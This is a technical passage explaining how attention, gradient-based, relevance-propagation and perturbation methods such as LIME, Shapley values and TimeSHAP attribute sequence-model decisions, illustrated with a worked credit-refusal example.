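They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the output was to the word and how much the output changed without it. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, agreement between attention and sensitivity was only 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts on hockey and baseball. It was much higher, around 0.65 for both kinds of text, in a simple model that didn't mix words before the attention layer. The researchers suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because its hidden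 state at one word also contains information about the others.

"Attention is not Explanation" then replaced the trained model's attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random often hardly changed the output. A computer search for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value frequently found almost completely different ones. In one negative review, the model had put most weight on "waste", and moving that weight to "was" gave the same prediction.

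The example account helps explain this. Suppose an attention layer took a weighted average of the four monthly scores of 1, −0.2, −1.16 and 0.072. Putting all the weight on month 4 gives 0.072, and so does putting 57 percent on month 1 and 43 percent on month 3, which means the weights can't be worked out from the output alone.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of attention weights with other measures but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of its parameters, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't necessarily make the original one false.

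They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two news datasets, performance barely changed, so attention wasn't doing anything there that needed explaining. For finding diabetes in hospital notes, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For film reviews in one dataset they were stable, but for patients without diabetes they varied a lot.
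- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple model that looked at each word in isolation. On diabetes, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a whole new model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. The simple model usually did badly with the new weights, scoring 0.503 on diabetes.

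The test with the simple model shows that attention weights carry information about which words matter for the task, but not that they explain why this LSTM reached a particular decision. The copied model is more worrying for anyone relying on a lender's explanation, because a company could train a model to make nearly the same decisions with its attention weights concentrated on more acceptable inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

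It is still unclear whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, partly because most of the early evidence came from text classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. Later results depend heavily on the model. In the benchmark on viewing histories, raw attention ranked events in almost the reverse of the correct order in one transformer and fairly well in another. *CVTA* (2026), on a model for irregular hospital measurements, reports that removing the three variables with the most attention increased the prediction error, while removing the three with the least had almost no effect. This is good evidence for that model's weights but little evidence about other models. Even faithful weights may not help the reader. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, picked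 tasks where attention agreed with other importance measures, and still found that it failed as an explanation in experiments with people.

Combining attention with the output's sensitivity to it works better. In Fan and colleagues' hospital tests, the combination beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and was about 15 times faster. They suggest adding an attention layer to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain. They report no harm to performance, although the F1 score for diabetic ketoacidosis, a rare emergency, fell from 0.168 to 0.057 in their results. In the benchmark on viewing histories, a similar method became much less faithful on long sequences in one transformer, so a lender with years of transactions can't assume that the approach will work.

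Attention can also be too coarse to give the reasons in a refusal letter. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), a study of models that predict when engines will fail, notes that its transformer's last attention layer can identify a time but not a sensor. A lender using the same design could tell an applicant that March mattered, but not whether the problem was a missed payment or a fall in income.

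## Tracing a decision back through the network

The model produces attention weights as it runs, but they describe only one step of its calculation. To find out how much each payment contributed to a score, a lender can trace the whole calculation from the score back to the inputs. Several methods do this, and all of them produce an attribution. Most assign a figure to every number that enters the model. In a model like Nubank's, the lender can add up the figures for each transaction's symbols, then add up the totals for transactions of the same kind.

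A simpler method is to read the score after each event, as *LISA* (Gupta and Schütze, 2018) does with the words of a sentence, but this can misstate how much an event affected the final decision. In the example account, the score fell by 1.2 in month 2 and by 0.96 in month 3, so the first missed payment appears to have had the larger effect. Much of that effect had faded, however, by month 4, when the lender made its decision.

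### Gradients and gradient times input

The gradient of the score with respect to an input measures how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly. Training a network requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every input in one backward pass.

In the example account, the gradients for the four payments are 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The first is 0.8³, or 0.512, because that payment goes through three months of forgetting. These gradients are the same for every customer without a settlement, so they don't yet explain this refusal. Multiplying each gradient by its input takes into account what the applicant did, and gives the same contributions as in the adverse action notice, 0.512, −0.64, −0.8 and 1, which sum to 0.072. The missed payment in month 3 counted most against the applicant.

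Multiplying the gradient by the input can hide an influential feature whose value is 0, such as the settlement flag. The share of the past score that the model keeps is k_t = 0.8 − 0.6d_t, where d_t is 1 in a month with a settlement and 0 otherwise. The gradient for month 4's flag is −0.6 × (−1.16) = 0.696, but the flag is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. A settlement in month 4 would have raised the score to 0.768 and got the loan approved. The applicant may not need to know this, since no settlement took place. But an auditor would want to know that a settlement can raise the score by wiping out a bad history, and the plain gradient shows this.

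Both methods can fail badly in a network with squashing functions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output equals the input up to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, although lowering it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A gate has the same problem near either end of its range. Its gradient with respect to the sum inside it is at most 0.25, and about 0.01 when the gate is at 0.99.

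Recurrence makes this worse because the backward pass multiplies the gradient by another factor at every step. Suppose a network with a single-number state follows the rule h_t = tanh(3h_(t−1) + x_t) and reads an input of 1, then three zeros. Its final state is 0.995. If the first input had been −1, the final state would have been −0.995, so that input decided the result. Yet the gradient of the final state with respect to that input is about 0.00005, because the state is on the flat part of tanh at every later step.

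A small gradient can correctly indicate forgetting, as in the example account, where a payment's gradient shrinks by a fifth every month because the model forgets the payment. But a gradient can also be small because the network has remembered an event so firmly that a small change no longer matters, and the gradient alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient at many points, not just at the actual input. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, the reference input against which it measures contributions. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way. The contribution of input i is

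IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Software approximates the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps.

The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-number network above, with a baseline of four zeros, the first input therefore gets the full 0.995. Nearly all of that comes from the steep part of the curve near the baseline.

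Completeness also provides a check on the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 percent, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM that translated text, because it was highly nonlinear. In the one-number network, averaging over 20 steps gives the first input only about 0.35, because most steps miss the steep part, while 300 steps give 0.95. A lender should compare the total with the change in the model's output for every explanation it sends, and add steps if they don't match.

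Choosing the baseline is harder. The choice makes a large difference even in the example account, where the calculation needs only one step because the rule just multiplies and adds.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms all 0 | 0 | 0.512 | −0.64 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.072 |
| Four payments on time | 2.952 | 0 | −1.28 | −1.6 | 0 | −2.88 |
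| First two missed, last two on time | 0.648 | 1.024 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.576 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. Credit records have no obvious equivalent. A payment term of 0 is neither a payment nor a missed payment, and a customer with no history may look risky to a lender. The last row uses the people who only just passed as the baseline, which is one of the comparisons that US regulators accept, and again leaves out the missed payment in month 2. A US lender therefore has a legal reason to prefer some baselines, but must still choose one and record the choice.

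The straight line can also pass through impossible inputs, such as a customer with 0.3 of a settlement. The training data contained no such customers, so the network's gradients there may be arbitrary.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with a proof that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions. Other reasonable methods can assign credit differently. If a score equals the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input equal to 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues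 concede that the choice between the two answers seems somewhat subjective.

### Relevance propagation through an LSTM

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and divides it among the numbers that produced it. It then divides each share in the same way until it reaches the inputs. Each share is called "relevance", and the method is designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Bach and co-authors proposed it in 2015 for image recognition.

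For a weighted sum, each part receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

R_j = Σ_s [a_j w_js / (z_s + ε · sign(z_s))] × R_s

Here a_j is the value being credited, w_js is its weight in sum s, z_s is the value of that sum, and R_s is the relevance to divide. If 3 and −1 add up to 2 and the relevance is 0.6, their shares are 0.9 and −0.3. The small constant ε prevents division by a number near zero, but it absorbs some relevance. In the example account, the last sum is 1 − 0.928 = 0.072, so little relevance is lost when ε is 0.001, but the two parts together would keep only 42 percent of it if ε were 0.1.

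This rule can't divide a product, and an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate in three places. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. With that rule, software can work back through the whole LSTM:

1. Divide the score among the final outputs h_T with the rule for sums.
2. Since h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), pass all of each output's relevance to the memory cell c_t and none to the output gate. Relevance goes through tanh unchanged, because tanh has one input and one output.
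3. Since c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_(t−1), divide the cell's relevance in proportion to the two products. The share of i_t ⊙ z_t goes to the candidate z_t, and the share of f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) goes to the previous cell. The gates get nothing.
4. Pass the candidate's relevance through its tanh, then divide it among this month's inputs, the previous outputs h_(t−1) and the learned constant. The constant keeps its share.
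5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the previous month, adding the relevance that its cell received directly to the relevance that arrives through its outputs. At the end, add up the relevance of the inputs in each month.

For the example account, this again assigns 0.512, −0.64, −0.8 and 1 to the four payments. In the one-number tanh network, it passes the full 0.995 back to the first input, a contribution that gradient times input missed.

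### Why the gate gets nothing

Arras and colleagues offer two reasons for their rule. One is that the designers of the LSTM introduced gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The other is mathematical. Arras and colleagues approximate the relevance of a gated signal as

R = σ(z_g) × tanh(z_s) × constant

where z_g is the sum inside the gate and z_s is the sum inside the signal. They then look for the nearest point at which R is zero, and give credit according to how far each sum has moved from there. A gate computed with σ never quite reaches zero, so R can be zero only if z_s is zero. The nearest such point has the same z_g as the actual input. Only the signal has moved, so it gets all the credit. The argument is exact if the signal isn't squashed, but only approximate with tanh.

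Splitting the credit for each product equally between the two numbers multiplied would give very different results. In the last month of the example account, the product 0.8 × (−1.16) receives −0.928, so the factor of 0.8 would get −0.464. Repeating the split back through the earlier months would give the four payments 0.064, −0.16, −0.4 and 1, and the factors would get the rest. A lender ranking its reasons by size would put month 4's factor ahead of both missed payments, although the model applies that factor to everyone without a settlement. Each step back also halves the remaining credit, so over a year the first payment would get 1/2,048 of its usual credit.

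But the rule of Arras and colleagues misses any information that the gates carry. They showed this by training a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward in a game where coins count only after the player picks up a money bag. The LSTM learned to open an input gate once the player had the bag, so that it would count the coins from then on. The rule gave credit to the coins but none to picking up the bag. Rules that gave the gate a share of the credit did detect the bag, but they found important words hardly better than chance when applied to an ordinary LSTM that classified film reviews.

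A debt settlement plays the same role as the money bag. In the earlier example, RETAIN gave no credit to the settlement in month 3, although the settlement raised the score by 0.096 to 0.168. The methods would divide the new score as follows, with a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients.

| Method | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Settlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.128 | −0.16 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.264 |
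| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.168 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 0.128 | −0.16 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.168 |

Gradient times input attributes the whole increase to the settlement, but its total is too high because it counts the effect twice, once for the settlement and once for the earlier payments. Integrated gradients divides the effect between them. Relevance propagation gives the same split as RETAIN, in which the total is correct but none of it is assigned to the settlement. A lender using relevance propagation should therefore find out which inputs affect the gates and test their effect separately.

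Another option is to redesign the LSTM to make it easier to explain. Arras and colleagues suggest fixing the forget gate at 1, making all new content positive, and computing the other gates only from earlier outputs. Contributions to a cell then neither fade nor cancel out. The network may need more memory cells to do the same job, and a lender would have to retrain it and check its accuracy.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a more general objection to relevance propagation. Its rules depend on how a network arranges its calculation, so two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still get different attributions. A lender that retrained its LSTM could send the same applicant a different reason even if no score had changed. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so one could argue that the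 explanation ought to depend on the procedure. That argument is fair if the intermediate steps mean something to the reader, but in an LSTM they rarely do.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, a method Murdoch, Liu and Yu published in 2018, can credit a group of events together. The user picks a group, such as the payments in months 2 and 3. The method then runs forwards through an LSTM and, at every step, splits the memory cell and the hidden state into a part that comes from the chosen events and a part that involves anything else.

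The method splits a squashed sum by averaging each term's effect over the orders in which the terms could be added. For tanh(2 − 1), which is 0.762, the 2 gets 1.244 and the −1 gets −0.482. The method splits a product of gate and signal by multiplying out the parts. A term counts towards the group if one factor comes from the group and the other comes from the group or a learned constant. The method multiplies both parts of the squashed memory cell by the output gate's full value, without splitting the gate. After the last step, multiplying the group's part of the hidden state by the output weights gives the group's contribution to the score.

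In the example account, months 2 and 3 together get −1.44, the sum of their separate contributions. In an LSTM, the group's contribution can differ from that sum, which shows that the events affected each other. This should help with cases like the money bag, since the bag and the coins could get credit as a group even if the bag gets little alone. But someone has to think of the right group to test. The method also needs a separate run for each event or group, so explaining 500 transactions one at a time takes 500 runs.

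### Transformers

A transformer's attention layers raise the same question as an LSTM's gates, because they multiply values by weights that depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats those weights as constants during the backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is equivalent to giving all relevance to the signal, which here is the values. The queries and keys, which determine the weights, therefore receive none.

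Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. They then need a rule for the softmax, the function that turns query–key matches into weights adding up to 1:

R_i = x_i × (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

Here x_i is a match, s_i is the weight it produced, and R′_i is that weight's relevance. The rule doesn't keep the total relevance constant. The softmax produces equal weights even when every match is zero, so some of the relevance belongs to no input, and the rule drops it. The remaining relevance passes from the matches through the queries and keys to the inputs.

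Between layers, a transformer also divides its numbers by a measure of their overall size. The usual linear approximation of this rescaling could lose 99 percent of the relevance, so AttnLRP passes relevance through the step unchanged.

Equal splitting works much better here than in the LSTM, probably in part because the halving happens once per attention layer rather than once per month. Its advantage over holding the weights constant was clearest in Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that uses extra gates to route each word to specialized subnetworks. When the model answered questions about a text, AttnLRP's highest-ranked word was part of the marked answer 96 percent of the time, against 50 percent with constant weights. The test is a rough guide because it assumes that the model relied only on the marked words, but it suggests that ignoring gates can make explanations much less accurate in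 models that have many of them.

Transformers get the order of events from a separate position signal. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of relevance propagation for transformers, including AttnLRP, ignore this signal. An explanation of a refused loan could therefore list the right payments but miss that their order caused the refusal.

A developer can run AttnLRP as ordinary gradient times input with a few of the gradient rules changed. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this with a forecasting model. But new kinds of layer need new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching rules to basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and following the record of operations that the software keeps for training. Arras, Puri and colleagues suggest checking any implementation by setting all the learned constants to zero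 and confirming that the relevance of the inputs adds up to the score. AttnLRP's softmax rule would fail this check even if implemented correctly, so the check suits the version with constant attention weights.

### State-space models

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began by applying gradient times input to the state-space model Mamba. The contributions didn't add up to the score. They traced the error to three parts of the network and changed how the backward pass treats each one:

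- Mamba's activation function multiplies a number by its own squashed value, x × σ(x). They treat σ(x) as a constant.
- The factors that control what the running state keeps, adds and releases depend on the input. They treat these as constants too.
- A gate multiplies the result, and gradient times input counts that product twice, as it did with the settlement. They treat half of the product as a constant, which removes the double counting and still gives the gate a share.

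The treatment of the running state mattered most. Without it, a measure of faithfulness on film reviews fell from 1.978 to 0.577, while leaving out either of the other changes lowered it much less. Holding those factors constant has the same drawback as in the LSTM, though, because the explanation would again leave out the settlement's effect on how much the model remembers.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a model that predicts medical occupations from short biographies. For nurses, 5.8 percent of the most relevant words were female words such as pronouns, and none were male. An auditor could similarly collect the top-ranked words from thousands of decisions and look for ones that stand in for nationality.

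A newer method dispenses with the backward pass. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use the fact that once the input has fixed all the factors, the final state is a plain sum:

h_T = Σ_s (A_T × … × A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

Each term is what the model added at step s, reduced by the forgetting at every later step. For the example account, the sum is 0.8³ − 0.8² − 0.8 + 1, and its terms are the four contributions seen earlier.

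READ then converts contributions to the state into contributions to the score. To do this, it measures how sensitive the score is to each layer's output, averaging over the change the layer made, much as integrated gradients does. It also corrects for a step in which Mamba blends neighbouring inputs, and gives less credit to inputs whose effects cancel out across layers. The sum is exact within a layer, but READ is only approximate across layers because it ignores how later layers transform the output of earlier ones.

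Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ on models that classify video clips. With the largest model, a plain prediction took 37 milliseconds and a prediction with a READ explanation took 162. MambaLRP originally needed almost 20 seconds, but took 180 milliseconds after the team rewrote its code. Integrated gradients took about two seconds with only 16 steps. A slower version of READ, at 209 milliseconds, used 0.06 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 7.01 for the rewritten MambaLRP. The lower memory use could matter to a bank that explains long transaction histories on ordinary hardware.

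READ was also less prone to crediting an input merely for its position. These video models process the first frame immediately before they read out the result, so its influence has had the least time to fade. On one dataset, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67 percent of clips and READ in 28 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. On another, READ was at chance level. A similar bias in a credit model could lead a lender to blame the latest payment in almost every letter. Running the method on random payment records would help reveal this bias.

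MambaLRP was more faithful than READ when the test covered place and time together, so these results don't make READ the better method overall. READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the relevant part of an instructional video 53 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 44 to 52 percent for frames picked at random. Nobody has yet shown that READ works on transactions or text.

One of the tests also suggests that gates do more than control information. Trędowicz and colleagues ran the model on one clip with the output gates from another, and it predicted the other clip's class in about 90 percent of cases. When they instead used the other clip's factors that control the running state, this happened in at most 2 percent. The test used only 40 pairs of clips per dataset, but in this model the gates largely determined the prediction. READ uses the gates' values to weight each contribution but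 doesn't trace which inputs set those values.

### Cost and access

| Method | Runs needed | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One forward, one backward | Misses inputs after saturation; counts gated signals twice |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 1,000 of each | Depends on the baseline; inaccurate with too few steps |
| Relevance propagation for LSTMs | One forward, one backward | Misses events that act only through gates |
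| Contextual decomposition | One forward per event or group | Misses interactions outside the chosen group |
| AttnLRP | One forward, one backward | Misses the effect of position |
| MambaLRP | One forward, one backward | Misses events that only change the memory; can favour inputs near the readout |
| READ | One forward | Approximate across layers; untested outside video |

The number of runs rarely matters for a single refusal letter. Memory can matter more, because a backward pass normally needs the stored intermediate results of every layer. Software can save memory by discarding some of these results and recalculating them when needed, which adds about one forward pass of computation.

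Lack of access to the model is often the main obstacle. Gradient times input and integrated gradients require the model's gradients, and the other methods also require reading or changing its internal steps. A bank can use all of these methods on an LSTM it runs itself. If it instead sends applications to a supplier and gets back only a score, it must either have the supplier compute the attribution or change the inputs and see how the score changes.

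## Explaining a decision by altering the input sequence

A bank that cannot see inside a supplier's model can find out which payments mattered by changing a record, submitting it again and comparing the two scores. These methods differ in what they replace the original data with and in how they combine the results.

### Changing one thing at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. It replaces one input, runs the model again and treats the change in the score as that input's contribution. In the example account, replacing month 3's payment term with 0 raises the score from 0.072 to 0.872, so the missed payment contributed −0.8. The other months get 0.512, −0.64 and 1. Gradient times input gives the same figures, because without a settlement the rule is a plain weighted sum. Occlusion takes one run for the original record and one for each transaction, so a record of 500 transactions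 needs 501 runs.

Occlusion can miss inputs that have the same effect. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one missed payment, and an applicant has missed two. Replacing only one of them with an on-time payment doesn't change the refusal, so occlusion gives each a contribution of zero, although together they caused it.

It can also count an effect twice. Suppose the lender compares the applicant's record with one in which the applicant paid in month 3 and had a debt settlement on record in month 4. The other payments are the same in both records, so there are four possible scores, one for each combination of the two months' entries.

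| | No settlement in month 4 | Settlement in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 missed | 0.072 (actual record) | 0.768 |
| Month 3 paid | 1.672 | 1.168 |

Changing only month 3 raises the score by 1.6, and adding only the settlement raises it by 0.696. The sum is 2.296, but making both changes raises the score by only 1.096, because the settlement raises the score of an applicant who missed month 3 but lowers the score of one who paid.

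### Fitting a simple model nearby

A lender can also change several things at once and fit a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or monthly payments.
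2. Create variations by removing random parts, and run the model on each one.
3. Give each variation a weight, π(z), that falls as it gets further from the original.
4. Fit a linear model g that uses only a few parts, by minimizing Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the original model's score for variation z.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94 percent accurate on posts it hadn't seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

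LIME's result depends on how quickly the weights fall. Suppose it uses the four scores above, and each change to the actual record divides a variation's weight by four. The missed payment then gets −1.36 and the missing settlement −0.456. If all four records have equal weight, the two get −1.0 and −0.096. If the weights fall very steeply, the figures are close to occlusion's −1.6 and −0.696. The lender's model does not determine which weights are right.

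The linear model may also fit badly. With equal weights, it predicts 0.372 for the applicant whose real score is 0.072. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the variations and showing it to the user. A lender that uses LIME should do this for every explanation it sends.

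### Shapley values

Shapley values consider every combination of inputs. The value for input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others are hidden. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i is revealed after them.

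Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Starting from the comparison record's score of 1.168, revealing the missed payment first lowers the score by 0.4, to 0.768. Revealing it second lowers the score by 1.6, from 1.672 to 0.072. The average is −1.0. Revealing the missing settlement first raises the score by 0.504, and revealing it second lowers the score by 0.696, for an average of −0.096. The two averages add up to −1.096, the difference between the two records' scores.

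A lender that ranked its reasons by these values would probably leave out the settlement, even though recording a settlement would by itself raise the score to 0.768 and reverse the refusal. The settlement's value is small because it averages the settlement's effect on this applicant with its opposite effect on someone who paid in month 3. Proofs also show that attributions can be uninformative about what happens when an input changes. A lender that wants to give advice should therefore test each change directly.

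In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing input must contribute zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others. Lundberg and Lee also presented KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's distance weights with (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where n is the total number of inputs, s is the number present, and C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. Combinations with almost all or almost none of the inputs get the most weight.

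The values also depend on which output the lender explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a model's probability and explaining its accept-or-reject decision can give a feature values with different signs and can change which feature is most important. In the example, only the actual record leads to refusal, and the other three lead to approval. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the missed payment and the missing settlement each get −0.5. This makes them equally important, whereas one was ten times as important as the other when the score was explained.

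### Choosing what to compare with

Lundberg and Lee's proof leaves open how to hide an input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different methods produce very different Shapley values. The simplest method is to replace hidden inputs with those of a baseline record. The lender can then choose the baseline to match the question, as with integrated gradients in the previous section.

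| Question | Payment term in the baseline | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counted for and against the applicant? | 0 (no information) | 0.512 | −0.64 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.072 |
| How does the record differ from a perfect one? | 1 (paid every month) | 0 | −1.28 | −1.6 | 0 | −2.88 |
| How does it differ from the average applicant's? | 0.8 | 0.102 | −1.152 | −1.44 | 0.2 | −2.290 |
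| Why did it fall short of the cut-off? | 0.169 | 0.425 | −0.748 | −0.936 | 0.831 | −0.428 |

Month 4 matters most when the baseline is no information. When the baseline is a customer who always pays, months 1 and 4 don't matter, and the two missed payments account for the whole fall from 2.952 to 0.072. The second baseline suits an applicant who wants to know what went wrong, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about how the model uses good payments.

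The baseline in the last row scores exactly 0.5, so the contributions add up to the applicant's shortfall. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that being able to set the baseline's output matters when a decision depends on a particular value. The drawback is that no customer has a payment term of 0.169.

A lender can avoid such invented customers by averaging the results over a group of real ones. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) sorts the training data into clusters and selects one as the comparison group. This makes the comparison more specific but can hide whatever the applicant shares with the group, just as comparing the applicant with people who only just passed hid the missed payment in month 2.

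Another option is to fill in the hidden inputs from real records that match the visible ones. This makes the altered records more realistic, but the method can credit an input the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two inputs, x and y, where the output is y². Nearly all records have an x of 1 and a y of 1 or 2, but in one rare record both are 5. The output for that record is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Knowing either input is enough to identify the record, so x and y each get half of the difference, 11.25. An auditor using this method could conclude that a model relies on nationality when it only uses something that correlates with nationality. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS had the same weakness.

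One study suggests that the version of Shapley values people see affects their confidence more than their decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made participants' decisions more accurate than having no explanation. Three versions, including the one with an average baseline, made them more confident. Participants often found the version with a baseline of zero confusing. The study used tabular data, not sequences, but a bank that shows Shapley values to its loan officers still has reason to check whether they improve decisions or only increase confidence.

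### TimeSHAP and the cost of long histories

Computing exact Shapley values for every event in a long history is impractical for a recurrent network, which lacks the shortcut available for tree models. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of combinations of events to evaluate by treating old events as a single input.

TimeSHAP starts with the latest event and works backwards. At each point, it divides the history into an older and a newer part and calculates the Shapley value of each, which takes only four combinations. When the older part's value falls below a chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP stops and uses KernelSHAP to calculate a value for each newer event and one for the older part as a whole. It can also calculate values for a feature, such as the amount, across all events, or for one feature of one event. It hides an input by replacing it with its average in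 the training data.

The shortcut can fail because large contributions with opposite signs can add up to a small total. In the example account, with a baseline of zeros, months 1 and 2 contribute 0.512 and −0.64, which total −0.128. With a tolerance of 0.15, TimeSHAP would group them, and the explanation would no longer show the missed payment in month 2. A lender should therefore check what is in the group before leaving it out of a letter.

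Bento and colleagues, from the fraud detection company Feedzai and universities in Lisbon, tested TimeSHAP on a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. The network uses logins, transactions and changes to account settings. Pruning with a tolerance of 0.025 shortened the median history from about 139 events to 14.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the score and earlier events for 59 percent. In one history of 286 events, the transaction the network flagged contributed almost nothing. The most important event was a change to the account settings four events earlier, followed by a login and a transaction, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts. A bank that explained only the latest transaction would have given the customer the wrong reason for blocking it.

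TimeSHAP also gave a high value to the customer's age. A later audit found that the network's rate of false alarms differed for older customers. The Shapley values couldn't have established this, since age might have helped to identify real fraud, but they gave the team a reason to examine the effect of age.

Recent work groups events by what they have in common. In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) explain an LSTM that predicts whether a loan application will be accepted or cancelled. They split each application's record where one step rarely follows another, such as between checking documents and making an offer. This reduced 30 events to about eight stages, few enough to run the model on every combination of them. For cancelled applications, the explanations pointed to repeated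 offers, and the last offer often had the strongest effect.

Values for single events were slightly more faithful than those for whole stages. Sahatova and colleagues argue that stages are easier to understand, which seems plausible for a loan file, though they don't report testing this with readers. The method helped less with permit files from a Dutch municipality. These contained 283 kinds of activity in such varied orders that the average stage was only about two events long.

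### Measuring what each new observation changed

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, present FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which measures how each new observation shifts the model's prediction. Its score for observation i at time t is

I = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) − KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1, i))

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. Here p_t is the prediction after all the observations at time t have arrived, p_(t−1) is the prediction before they arrive, and p_(t−1, i) is the prediction from only the earlier history and observation i. The score is the total shift from p_(t−1) to p_t minus the part that observation i leaves unexplained. To calculate it, FIT needs plausible values for the other observations at time t. A second model, trained on past records, generates these values from the history and observation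 i.

Suppose a customer's estimated risk of default rises from 10 to 40 percent in a month with a missed payment and a fall in income. If the missed payment alone would have raised the risk to 35 percent, the missed payment's score is 0.311 − 0.005 = 0.306, so it accounts for nearly all of the increase.

FIT's score doesn't show whether an observation raised or lowered the risk, so a lender has to check that separately before writing a refusal letter. FIT also measures the effect an observation has when it arrives, as reading the model's score after each event does, rather than how much of that effect remains when the lender decides. It is therefore better suited to continuous monitoring than to explaining refusals.

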